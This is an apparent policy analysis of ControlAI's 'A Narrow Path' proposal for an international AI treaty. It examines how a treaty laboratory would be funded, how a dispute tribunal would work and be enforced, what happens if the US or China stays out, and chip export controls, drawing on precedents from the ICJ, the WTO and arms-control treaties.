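OpenAI's history is a warning here. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit so that it would not have to seek financial returns. In 2019 it created a company that could raise capital but capped investors' profits, and in 2025 it removed the cap as part of a restructuring. Each change was made for a practical reason, the expense of the research, but gave investors a larger claim on the results.

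Subscriptions have a different problem, which is that revenue grows when the laboratory releases more capable models and lets more people use them, so every extra test or restriction costs it money. Customers can also copy some of the laboratory's abilities without stealing anything, by training their own models on the answers they receive. It is also unclear whether greater productivity would help, because the laboratory would have no competitors to outpace if the ban on them works, and ControlAI wants 20 years without superintelligence.

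Some sources of revenue would do less harm. CFG would fund its laboratory mainly through contributions from the EU, member countries and private partners, with some income from licensing technology and renting out computing capacity. CFG's earlier proposal would accept private money only after rigorous screening. ControlAI's laboratory could similarly license narrow products, such as a tool for designing medicines, after the commission had approved them. Member states should pay for the research on general-purpose AI themselves, several years in advance, so that the laboratory can delay or abandon a model without losing its budget.

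## What could the tribunal decide, and who would enforce its rulings?

The tribunal would settle disputes under the treaty, such as a government's complaint that the commission had wrongly accused it of cheating. It is unconfirmed who could bring a case under *A Narrow Path*, against whom and about what. It is also unconfirmed how judges would be chosen, what remedies would be available and whether the tribunal could overturn the commission's decisions. Existing courts show the options and how well they work against powerful states.

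Jurisdiction is a court's legal power to hear a case. A binding judgment creates a legal duty to obey. Enforcement is whatever makes an unwilling loser comply. In most countries these go together, because the same state runs the courts and the police. An international court may have clear jurisdiction and give binding judgments with nobody to enforce them.

### Who could bring a case?

The rules of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court and the obvious model, would suit the tribunal badly because they allow only states to be parties to a case. Private individuals write to the court almost every day and receive a standard reply saying so, according to Suedi's *The Individual in the Law of the International Court of Justice* (2025). The rule also excludes international organisations, so if the tribunal copied it, the commission could not bring a case against a member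 that broke the limits and would have to find another government willing to do so.

The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea is a less famous but better model. It hears disputes over mining on the ocean floor, which the International Seabed Authority regulates. The EU's Court of Justice has even greater powers.

| | ICJ | Seabed Disputes Chamber | EU Court of Justice |
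|---|---|---|---|
| Who may bring a case? | States | States, the Authority, and companies with mining contracts | Member states, EU institutions, and people or companies directly affected |
| Can it review the regulator's decisions? | Only indirectly, for example in a non-binding opinion | Yes, but it may not replace the Authority's discretion with its own | Yes, and it can annul them |
| Who chooses the judges? | The UN General Assembly and Security Council, without vetoes | The law-of-the-sea judges, from among themselves | The member governments, by common accord |

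The seabed rule on review would work well for compute thresholds. Judges could ask whether the commission had the power to lower a threshold, followed its own procedure and treated members equally. They would not decide whether a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is safer than one of 10²⁵, because the commission's scientists know more about that. The lower threshold should stay in force during the case, because otherwise any member could delay it by suing.

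Companies and employees also need a way to bring complaints. International organisations usually have immunity in national courts, so a researcher the laboratory dismissed or a supplier it didn't pay might have nowhere to bring a claim. A United Nations (2025) document on such disputes covers negotiation, mediation, ombudsmen and fact-finding, which would be enough for most contract disputes. A company that loses its licence should normally sue its national regulator in its own country's courts, since the regulator made the decision.

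Governments would also have to consent to the tribunal's jurisdiction. Most states have never accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over all their legal disputes. *Strengthening the International Rule of Law*, a book chapter that advocates binding adjudication for every state, calls international legal institutions "a job half-done". An AI treaty could make consent a condition of membership, so that a government could not join for the benefits and later refuse to appear before the tribunal.

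### A hidden training run

Suppose the commission notices that a military base in a member state is using enough electricity to run 100,000 AI chips. It accuses the government of hiding a training run above the limit. The government replies that the computers simulate weapons, and refuses to hand over any records, citing national security.

Before considering the evidence, the judges would have to decide whether national security puts the case outside their jurisdiction. Some treaties allow this. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a state exclude disputes about military activities from compulsory settlement, and China did so in 2006. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules contain an exception for essential security interests. A WTO panel decided in 2019 that it could review a government's use of the exception, but the United States maintains that each government decides for itself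 when the exception applies. An AI treaty with such an exception would be nearly useless, because a government could call any advanced training run military.

The member may still have a real secret to protect. Governments simulate nuclear weapons on very large computers, for example, and would not show the details to judges from rival countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that verification risks leaking sensitive information. The tribunal therefore needs a way to find out whether these chips trained a model above the limit without learning what else happens at the base.

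Technical records could help. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would then provide a record of the training, and inspectors would check that the recorded training could have produced those snapshots. A few experts whom both sides accepted could make this check inside the base and report only the result. *Article IX* of MIRI's book draft contains a similar compromise for research restrictions. Auditors would work inside selected high-risk organisations, and their reports to the executive council would keep secrets confidential as far as possible. But if the government had bought its chips secretly, they might not save snapshots, and the tribunal would need other evidence. Miotti's 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, includes protection for whistleblowers,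 who may be the best source on a secret project.

If the government still refused, the judges would have to decide what to infer from its refusal. The ICJ faced this question in its first case, *Corfu Channel*, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships in 1946. Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the court drew no unfavourable conclusion from this. But the court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence against Albania, because Albania alone controlled the place where the evidence would be. The WTO's appeal judges were stricter in 1999, when they confirmed that a panel may draw an unfavourable conclusion from a government's refusal to supply information.

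The tribunal should combine these approaches. Secrecy alone should not prove a violation, because every secret military computer would then count as one. If the commission could also show unexplained chip purchases, a power supply typical of AI training and the recruitment of AI researchers, the government should have to offer an inspection or lose the case. This resembles the burden of proof that Miotti and Wasil wanted to place on companies. It would occasionally condemn an innocent government that refused an inspection to protect its secrets.

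### Could a court act before the run ends?

The tribunal's final judgment would almost certainly come after a training run had finished, when a government already had a model it could copy and hide. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, 100,000 H100 chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. The ICJ took more than two years to decide *Nicaragua v. United States*, and the arbitrators in the South China Sea case took three and a half.

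Courts deal with this problem through interim measures, which are temporary orders that protect the parties' rights until judgment. The tribunal would need the power to order a government to:

- pause the training run
- preserve the model, the chips and all training records
- keep the model off other computers, and not use it
- admit inspectors, or at least let them install meters that show whether the chips are working

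Deleting the model should wait for the judgment, since it would destroy evidence and the government might be innocent.

The ICJ has shown that judges can issue interim orders quickly. In March 1999 Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand, and the court issued its order the next day. Arizona executed him that day anyway. In 2001 the court ruled that its interim orders are legally binding. An equally fast tribunal could not stop a training run if the government ignored its order.

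It would make more sense to pause the run first and argue afterwards. The commission could order a pause of, say, 14 days once its evidence reached a set standard, and the tribunal would have to confirm or cancel the order within that time. Scholefield and colleagues would similarly let an international network of AI safety institutes pause development without waiting for a court. At $2 an hour per chip, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 14 days would waste about $67 million. That is a large loss if the accusation is mistaken, but small compared with the danger ControlAI attributes to superintelligence. The treaty could make the commission pay compensation for pauses it ordered without good evidence, which would also discourage careless accusations.

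The EU can fine members that disobey its Court of Justice and deduct unpaid fines from the money it owes them. In May 2021 the court ordered Poland to stop mining at Turów, a coal mine near the Czech border, while it considered a Czech complaint. Poland kept mining, so the court fined it €500,000 a day. When Poland didn't pay, the European Commission deducted about €68 million from its EU funds. The tribunal could do the same only if members regularly received something valuable from the treaty system, such as access to the laboratory's models. But the fine didn't make Poland close the mine, and a government that expected superintelligence to make it supreme would ignore a much larger one.

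### What happened when powerful states lost

**Nicaragua v. United States.** In April 1984 Nicaragua asked the ICJ to stop the United States from mining its harbours and supporting the Contra rebels. Anticipating the case, the United States had tried three days earlier to exclude disputes with Central American states from its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, although it had promised six months' notice of any such change. The court held it to that promise, and the United States withdrew from the proceedings. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed Nicaragua compensation.

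Under the UN Charter, a state that wins at the ICJ can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did so. In October 1986, 11 of the 15 Council members voted for a resolution calling for full compliance, three abstained, and the United States vetoed it. Nicaragua never received the compensation, and a new government dropped the claim in 1991.

ControlAI's design might repeat this failure. The passage quoted at David Wood's webinar suggests that the plan's Executive Board has permanent members with vetoes. If the Board also enforces the tribunal's rulings, the United States or China could lose a case and then veto the penalty. The treaty should therefore make penalties part of the tribunal's judgment, so that they take effect without a Board vote.

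In January 2013 the Philippines began arbitration against China over the South China Sea, under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China refused to take part, but it had accepted compulsory arbitration when it ratified the convention in 1996, so the case went ahead without it. When China did not choose an arbitrator, the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea chose one for it. In July 2016 the arbitrators ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources within its "nine-dash line", which covers most of the South China Sea.

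They also ruled that they had no jurisdiction over the dispute most likely to turn violent, a standoff between Chinese and Philippine vessels at Second Thomas Shoal, because it was a military activity. A similar exception in an AI treaty would prevent its tribunal from ruling on military training runs.

China called the award void and has kept its ships in the disputed waters, and the convention has no body that could make them leave. Several governments, including the United States and Indonesia, have still relied on the award when rejecting China's claims. The case shows that a treaty can keep a great power from blocking a judgment, which Nicaragua's experience with enforcement would not suggest.

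**The WTO's Appellate Body.** Trade law has stronger enforcement without a world police force, because a country that wins a case can get permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods. Bayer (2025), who wants the EU to lead the creation of an international AI organisation, cites the WTO as an example of dispute settlement backed by a treaty and economic leverage.

The WTO's Appellate Body was vulnerable because every WTO member had to agree to the appointment of each judge. It had seven judges and needed three to hear an appeal. The United States thought the judges had exceeded their powers and blocked new appointments from 2017. In December 2019 the number of judges fell to one, so the body could no longer take new cases.

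A country that loses before a first-instance panel can now block the ruling by appealing to a court that no longer functions. The United States did this in January 2023, after panels rejected its claim that national security justified its steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States alone had disabled the court for every member, without leaving the organisation or breaking its appointment rules.

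The EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others responded in 2020 with the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, promising to take appeals against one another to arbitrators instead. By mid-2025 Japan, Malaysia, the Philippines and Britain had joined, and the arrangement covered more than 50 of the WTO's 166 members, counting the EU's countries separately. In July 2025 its arbitrators ruled partly for the EU and against China in a case about Chinese court orders that kept patent holders from suing abroad. The United States had not joined by then and was still blocking the Appellate Body. Any of this may have changed since.

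The AI tribunal could fairly easily avoid the WTO's problem, where one member can block the appointment of appeal judges. Judges should stay in office until they are replaced, members should elect them by majority, and an outside official should fill any seat that stays empty too long. The ICJ's elections show that great powers can accept having no veto over judges. Russia's candidate lost in 2023, and Russia remained subject to the court's statute. An interim arrangement for hearing appeals, like the one some WTO members use, is a useful backup, but it binds only those who join. Trade partners benefit from theirs even without the United States, but an AI treaty would gain much less from such an arrangement if the country with the largest data centres stayed out.

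### What a ruling can do without force

A ruling can still change how other governments respond. The commission's members have commercial and military reasons to accuse a rival, so a government that doubts the accusation has little reason to trust their vote. It is more likely to be convinced by independent judges who have heard both sides. The treaty could also release members from specific obligations to a state that disobeys a judgment, as the WTO does with tariffs. Each government could then stop chip exports or scientific cooperation on its own, without another vote that the losing state could veto.

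The tribunal might be even more useful when the accused government is innocent. A government can't easily clear itself by denying the accusation, but a finding that the computers on its military base really do simulate weapons could keep its rivals from abandoning the treaty. Similarly, under *Article I* of MIRI's book draft, dispute resolution should minimise unnecessary "protective actions", which parties could take against a suspected superintelligence project.

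The tribunal could also make it easier for the United States and China to give up their vetoes over inspections. If judges could quickly cancel an inspection unsupported by evidence, each government would have some protection from its rivals without being able to block every inspection of its own data centres. Both would first have to trust the judges, so the tribunal would need to build that trust by settling smaller disputes before it ruled on a great power's training run.

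## What would be left of the three bodies if a great power stayed out?

A great power that stayed out would have no obligations to the commission, the laboratory or the tribunal. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state without its consent. Under Article 35, an outside state takes on an obligation only if it expressly accepts it in writing. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, but like other governments it treats this rule as customary law, which comes from what states consistently do because they consider it a duty.

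There are ways to bind a state that refuses to join a treaty, but they don't work against a great power. A ban on superintelligence could become customary law, although a state that had objected from the start would be exempt. The UN Security Council can also impose duties on every UN member, as it did in 2004 when it ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups. But the United States or China could veto a similar resolution on AI.

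Members may still agree among themselves how to treat an outsider. Under Article I of the agreement that MIRI proposed in 2025, members are not obliged to enforce the ban on non-members, but they must help with reasonable measures to enforce it, or at least not obstruct them. They owe this duty to one another, and an outsider that trained a forbidden model would not be breaching the agreement.

### Who has the chips and the models?

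Frontier AI is concentrated in two countries. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in Epoch's dataset of AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power, and Chinese owners have reasons to hide their machines, so the true shares could be quite different. Stanford University's AI Index attributed 40 of the notable models of 2024 to American institutions, 15 to Chinese ones and three to European ones. In early 2026 Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023.

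China can probably do more than its share of the chips suggests. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, a model it released in December 2024. That is under a third of the level at which ControlAI would require a training licence, yet V3 was competitive with the leading American models of the time.

Other countries matter mostly as suppliers. MIRI's Technical Governance Team describes a very narrow supply chain for AI chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that etch the smallest circuits, and two Korean companies and one American one dominate the market for the memory the chips use. The team concludes that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art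 AI chips. The United States and China are therefore the countries that could do the most damage by staying out.

### What each body could do

| | Both great powers outside | One outside | Both inside, but able to block or leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Regulates AI on members' territory and publishes warnings about outside projects | Can also verify one great power's restraint, for as long as it lasts | Monitors both, until one blocks an inspection or leaves |
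| Laboratory | Does safety research and builds narrow tools, well behind the frontier | Could reach the frontier, but may become one side's entry in a race | Does research for both, though a departing member keeps what it learned |
| Tribunal | Settles disputes between members | Can also judge one great power | Can judge both, if they accept its rulings |
| Could they prevent superintelligence? | No | Only if the outsider holds back by choice | As long as both comply |

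**With both the United States and China outside**, the commission could still have many data centres to regulate. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of those that other organisations use. Many of these data centres are in other countries, whose laws apply to any company operating there. If Ireland joined, an American company would have to obey the commission's limits at its Irish data centre, but could avoid them by doing the same training run in Texas.

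The laboratory would have less to offer. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Gus Docker asked Miotti why a country like Nigeria should sign if its economy might grow faster outside. Miotti answered that superintelligence threatens Nigeria too, and that the laboratory would share its results with the countries that signed, once it had proven them safe. It might release more dangerous results only to members' governments. This is a reasonable offer if the laboratory has the best AI in the world. With both great powers outside, an American or Chinese company could sell Nigeria something better without asking it to give anything up.

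The laboratory could still work on problems that don't require the largest models, such as tests for dangerous abilities or equipment for checking how chips are used, and outsiders could use that research too. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* addresses its recommendations to France, Britain, the EU and other willing governments that do not lead in AI. But it proposes that they establish a worldwide system, so a club of such countries would be only a first step.

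The closest precedent is the nuclear ban treaty. Since January 2021 it has prohibited its members from developing, testing or possessing nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Its supporters see it as a step towards abolition, while opponents think it is divisive and could undermine the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, an overview by an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. An AI treaty without either great power might meet the same objection from governments trying to negotiate with Washington and Beijing elsewhere.

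**If one great power stayed out**, the effect would depend heavily on which one. Without China, the members could still have most of the world's AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes an AI project led by the United States and its allies that would fit this case. The laboratory would be strong, but the commission would have to restrain its strongest member while that member's rival kept developing AI. If American developers stopped, Chinese developers working at their past pace would close the average gap in about seven months.

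The American government would then have to decide whether to let China pull ahead. On the podcast Miotti warned that this kind of pressure wears down a country's safety rules. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their models. People in member countries could download a model that nobody there was allowed to train, and the commission would have to deal with the violation.

It would be worse if the United States stayed out. By Epoch AI's figures, the remaining countries, including China, would have about a quarter of the computing power, and the commission would have no authority over any of the leading developers. China would give up trying to catch up with the United States in return for promises from countries that were not ahead of it.

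In either case the laboratory could end up racing the outsider. Its members would want it to keep up, and each advance by the outsider would give them an argument for raising the laboratory's upper limit. A separate commission could refuse, but the governments asking for a higher limit would also fund the commission and could leave it.

MIRI's team lists further problems that would be most severe if a great power stayed out. Members might secretly move forbidden research to its territory. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a small number of researchers moving there could make a large difference. Members would also have to pay to monitor that country. This expense would be harder for small countries to bear and might discourage them from joining in the early years, when few members would share it.

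The tribunal could not hear a case against a great power that stayed out, and it might have difficulty with a case against a member if deciding it meant judging the outsider's conduct. In 1995 the ICJ refused to decide Portugal's complaint against Australia over its treaty with Indonesia about the seabed near East Timor, because it would first have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not consented to its jurisdiction. An AI tribunal could usually avoid this problem. If a member had sold chips to an outsider's superintelligence project, the judges could decide whether the sale broke the member's own obligations without ruling on the project.

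If both great powers joined, the three bodies would formally have most of their intended powers, even if each great power could veto an inspection or leave. The commission would receive regular reports and chip records from both. A refusal to admit inspectors would also give the other members some reason to suspect a violation.

Great powers use their right to leave treaties. In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited defences against nuclear missiles since 1972. In 2019 it left the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, in force since 1988, after accusing Russia of testing a banned missile. Still, both treaties lasted about 30 years, longer than the 20 ControlAI asks for. They also survived violations. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar station near Krasnoyarsk that the Anti-Ballistic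 Missile Treaty forbade. It admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the station, but members of an AI treaty might not get a chance to repair an equivalent breach.

MIRI's proposed agreement would make leaving slower. A departing state would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters and other assets useful for building superintelligence. The other members could still act against it after it left if it began racing to build superintelligence. These terms would legally bind a former member only because it had accepted them when it joined, and a determined great power might ignore them. Disabled chips would be a more reliable safeguard than the legal duty. But the rule also makes joining less attractive, since a government would be promising to give up its most valuable computers if it ever left.

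### Why partial membership works for research but not for a ban

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished several ways individual efforts can combine to produce a common benefit. Sometimes only the best effort counts. If one laboratory discovers how to inspect an AI system's reasoning and publishes the method, everyone can use it, however little the others contributed. Sometimes the efforts add together, as with cuts in pollution. Sometimes the result depends on the weakest effort, as when each household builds the flood wall along its own stretch of the river and the water comes in over the lowest section.

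The laboratory's research is mostly of the first kind, so it can start with a few able members. Governments already cooperate on AI safety research without a treaty that binds everyone. Scholefield and colleagues note that 33 countries contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. They also note that the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada have AI safety institutes or similar bodies.

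Setting standards is closer to the second kind. Each country that applies a good standard makes its own people somewhat safer, and companies may follow the standard elsewhere because making one product is cheaper. Getting a great power to join can even weaken a standard. The Council of Europe's convention on AI (2024) was the first binding international AI treaty, and the United States and the European Commission dominated the negotiations. According to GPPi, a research institute in Berlin, the compromises included exemptions for private companies and national security. Similar exemptions could cover the frontier AI companies and military laboratories that ControlAI's commission would most need to supervise.

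Preventing superintelligence depends on whoever does least to prevent it. Suppose ten projects could each build superintelligence, and each has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in any year. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent a year. If nine stop, it falls to 5 per cent, but over 20 years the remaining project still has a 64 per cent chance of success. A treaty that covered nine of the ten projects would delay superintelligence but would probably still fail to prevent it.

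The real numbers are unknown, and the projects affect one another. The last project might slow down because it no longer had competitors, or speed up because it could hire their researchers, but the members would not gain control over it either way.

MIRI's team writes that partial adoption is not a deal-breaker, but the coalition it has in mind already includes the United States and China, along with suppliers such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. It expects countries outside the coalition to be short of chips, though it acknowledges that better algorithms could eventually make up for the shortage. It also thinks a halt by the leading country alone would most likely fail, because the country in second place would catch up and continue. Its argument therefore gives little support to a treaty without China, though it does support one without a country such as Brazil.

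### Treaties that faced the same problem

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has nearly 180 ratifications, but nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can enter into force have not done so. Russia became one of the nine in 2023, when it revoked its ratification. Governments still hold conferences to encourage the holdouts to ratify, and a joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls for the treaty to enter into force as soon as possible.

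Much of the test-ban treaty works even though it is not in force. A preparatory commission has built more than 300 monitoring stations around the world, and they detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. No other country is known to have carried out a test explosion from 1999 to 2025. ControlAI's commission could likewise begin to measure computing power before its treaty was in force, although the test-ban organisation can't send inspectors to a suspected test site until its own treaty is in force. The voluntary restraint on testing is a weaker precedent for AI, because the United States had already carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests when it stopped and could maintain its weapons without more, while an AI company that stopped today would be giving up its next product.

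The International Criminal Court opened in 2002 after needing ratification by only 60 countries, which could be any countries. The United States, China, Russia and India are not among its more than 120 members, but it can try their citizens for crimes committed on a member's territory. This is compatible with Article 34 because the duty not to commit war crimes falls on individuals, and the treaty places no duty on their governments. An AI tribunal with the same kind of jurisdiction could hear a case against American executives whose company carried out a forbidden training run in a member country.

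The International Criminal Court's record with great powers is mixed. It issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin in 2023, and he stayed away from a summit in South Africa that year because South Africa, as a member, would have had to arrest him. In 2024 he visited Mongolia, another member, which did not arrest him. The United States has twice imposed sanctions on the court's officials. The court can still be worthwhile if it convicts only some war criminals, since each conviction has value by itself. Stopping only some superintelligence projects would be less useful, because any project that continued could still succeed.

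The Ottawa convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel landmines and has more than 160 members, is the best evidence that a treaty can influence countries that refuse to join. In 2014 the United States promised not to use such mines outside the Korean peninsula, and the legal trade in them has almost disappeared. The treaty isn't the only cause, because the United States had already banned exports in 1992. The American promise also didn't hold. President Trump cancelled it in 2020, President Biden restored it in 2022, and in 2024 Biden sent mines to Ukraine.

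Later events in Europe are more worrying for ControlAI. Russia, which never joined, has laid vast numbers of mines in Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave the convention, citing the threat from Russia. Five members had decided that the ban was too dangerous to keep while one powerful country stayed outside it, which is the process Miotti fears for AI. And governments might expect superintelligence to have far greater military value than landmines.

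Miotti offered human cloning as a more hopeful example. He said it was a valuable technology that the United States, China and Russia had all quickly banned. The United States actually has no federal law against cloning a person, though several states ban it. Scientists have mostly refrained from cloning people even without a worldwide treaty, which suggests a strong taboo can work. But cloning never seemed likely to give a country dominance over its rivals, and companies were not spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

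### When should the treaty take effect?

The entry-into-force rule in *A Narrow Path* is unconfirmed. On the podcast, Miotti described some countries putting the system into practice together, then monitoring and sanctioning countries that did not follow it. That sounds like a treaty that could start with only some countries, as his 2023 draft could.

*A Narrow Path* calls for institutions that do not collapse under geopolitical rivalry, and limits on AI cannot meet that aim if they bind only one of the two main rivals, the United States and China. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would also need both countries as members to be effective, according to its announcement, *New AI safety treaty paper out*. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for a scenario about rapid AI progress, starts his 2026 plan with a verified deal between the two countries, as he explains in 80,000 Hours' *AI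 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Requiring a set number of ratifications would not guarantee that the countries with frontier AI developers join. The High Seas Treaty took effect in January 2026, 120 days after its 60th ratification, and any 60 countries could have met that threshold. An AI treaty with the same rule could take effect even if none of its members had a frontier developer.

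A treaty could instead take effect once countries with a set share of the world's computing power had ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a similar rule, which required ratification by at least 55 states, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused to join, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which did not ratify until 2004. On Epoch AI's figures, a 55 per cent threshold for computing power would make the United States indispensable but not China, because the countries other than China together have about 85 per cent. To make China indispensable too, the threshold would have to be higher than that, for example 90 per cent. But if China's true share were 9 per cent, the others could still reach that threshold without it. Nobody knows the shares that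 precisely, so the treaty should simply name both countries as required ratifiers.

The treaty should probably not name anyone else, because each extra name gives another government the power to hold it up, as the list of 44 has shown. Taiwan would be a particular problem. Its factories make it one of the most important places for the commission to monitor, but most governments, including the United States, do not recognise it as a state, and China would object to its ratifying as one. Taiwan belongs to the WTO as a "separate customs territory", and an AI treaty could include it under a similar label.

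Naming the United States and China still lets either block everything, so the treaty should take effect in two stages. After perhaps 20 ratifications by any states, the commission's technical staff could start measuring computing power, the laboratory could start research that needs no dangerous models, and members could elect the judges. The binding international limits would begin once both great powers had ratified. Until then, national bans from Phase 0 would continue to apply. The laboratory should withhold its most valuable results until the second stage. Otherwise, members would already have most of the benefits and less reason to press for the limits.

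The second stage might never come, as with the test ban, and would probably be slow if it did. IDDRI, a French research institute, puts the average time between signature and entry into force at four years for recent environmental agreements, not counting negotiations. In October 2024, Miotti expected superintelligence within three to 15 years.

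## How could members bring in or restrain a state that stays out?

Members of ControlAI's three proposed bodies could reward a state for joining, or make staying out expensive or dangerous. The executive summary of *A Narrow Path* contains no rewards or penalties, and whether the full plan does is unconfirmed. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Miotti mentioned one reward, access to the laboratory's results, and one penalty, sanctions. Other proposals would also use access to chips, import bans and the threat of sabotage.

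### Weak incentives in Phase 0

Gideon Daniel Giftson T's entry in Apart Research's 2025 sprint examined six policies from the plan and found that states would need more incentives to sign the treaty, according to the abstract reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*. The entry's reviewer saw too little incentive to join under Phase 0.

The submission also recommends oversight of chips from the factory onwards, and a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. A moratorium would make joining less attractive, because each member would give up more. Chip oversight could become an incentive to join, but only if the countries with the factories sold chips to members alone.

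This was one entry in a short sprint, with a one-sentence review, but the problem is real. If a ban prevents superintelligence, it protects every country, including those that never joined. A government can therefore benefit from the ban without joining, while its companies keep developing AI that members have forbidden. Companies in countries considering joining would point to those competitors and lobby against the treaty.

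### Rewards for joining

The member states would control access to the laboratory's results. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which states that give up nuclear weapons can expect help with civil nuclear technology. Such help can be diverted to weapons. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s for peaceful use, and India used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test in 1974. Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which ties exports to inspections. In 2008 the group exempted India at the urging of the United States, though India had still not joined the treaty. A state that stays out can therefore get much of what members receive if a powerful country supports it.

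Withholding safety research from states that stay out would also be unwise. If the laboratory found a way to detect deception by an AI system and did not share it, developers in those states would be more likely to lose control of a system, and an accident would harm members too. The laboratory should publish safety methods that do not make models more capable. Medicines, software and other commercial products would be better rewards for joining, though members would have to wait for the laboratory to invent them.

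MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* offers members an immediate reward by letting them keep using existing AI. It also suggests attracting reluctant states with security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country without chip factories would struggle to run any AI models if it stayed out. This makes joining a strong offer to most countries, but only if the coalition controls the supply of chips.

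### How chip controls would work

The companies that dominate the chip supply chain are in a few countries, so those governments can restrict the supply to a state that stays out. The countries include the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. Japanese companies make essential chipmaking equipment and chemicals.

MIRI's book draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, combines several restrictions:

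- Parties would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse sales to non-parties.
- They would also refuse to sell chipmaking equipment to non-parties. Even a party could buy it only after an assessment of the risk that it would divert the equipment or leave the treaty.
- Other advanced chips could go to non-parties only with the agency's authorisation. The draft counts any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology as advanced, which includes many chips in ordinary electronics.
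- A factory that the agency could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

The draft lets people keep groups of chips equivalent to up to 16 H100s without monitoring. At 40 per cent of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit for a training run. A thousand would need about a month. At the price MIRI gives, roughly $500,000 for 16, a thousand would cost about $31 million, which almost any government could afford. Customs officers would therefore have to catch nearly all large shipments, but past controls have let many through. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before.

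*Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, the commentary on these rules from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, suggests that parties could also stop outsiders from remotely renting chips or using AI models in member countries. This would increase economic pressure but might make members less safe. Inspectors can watch what a foreign customer does with rented chips in a monitored data centre, and a customer who can't rent has more reason to build one at home. Controlled rental might work better as a reward for countries that agree not to build their own data centres. If smuggling proved impossible to stop, the commentary's fallback is to end all production of new AI chips, which would deprive members of them too.

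### Export controls in practice

The United States briefly tried to use chip sales to influence other countries on a large scale. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. According to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, 18 close allies could buy controlled chips without a licence, and the United States would by default refuse sales to 23 countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia. The remaining countries formed the middle tier.

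According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, the rule aimed to keep countries in the middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier, which it set at 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies in that tier could import more chips if they cut supply-chain ties with China and met strict compliance standards. The commission could use a similar bargain to reward good national regulation. But the American rule gave other countries no say in how the United States used its chips, and some governments resented their place in the ranking. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect.

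Policy towards China also loosened. On 13 January 2026, the United States began considering applications to export Nvidia's H200, a chip just below the American frontier, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them (Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). Exporters must certify, among other things, that the sales will not materially delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. These conditions protect American buyers and do not require China to restrict its AI development. The change also does not guarantee sales. HotHardware reported that Nvidia's forecast assumed no revenue from Chinese data centres (*NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*, 2026).

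The commission could not rely on chip export controls that one government can relax whenever its commercial or diplomatic interests change. If the United States joined, the treaty should require the commission's consent before any member resumed chip sales to a state outside it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a separate Secure Chips Agreement as its counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This agreement would give chip tracking a more permanent basis than one country's export rules.

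### Could chip controls stop China?

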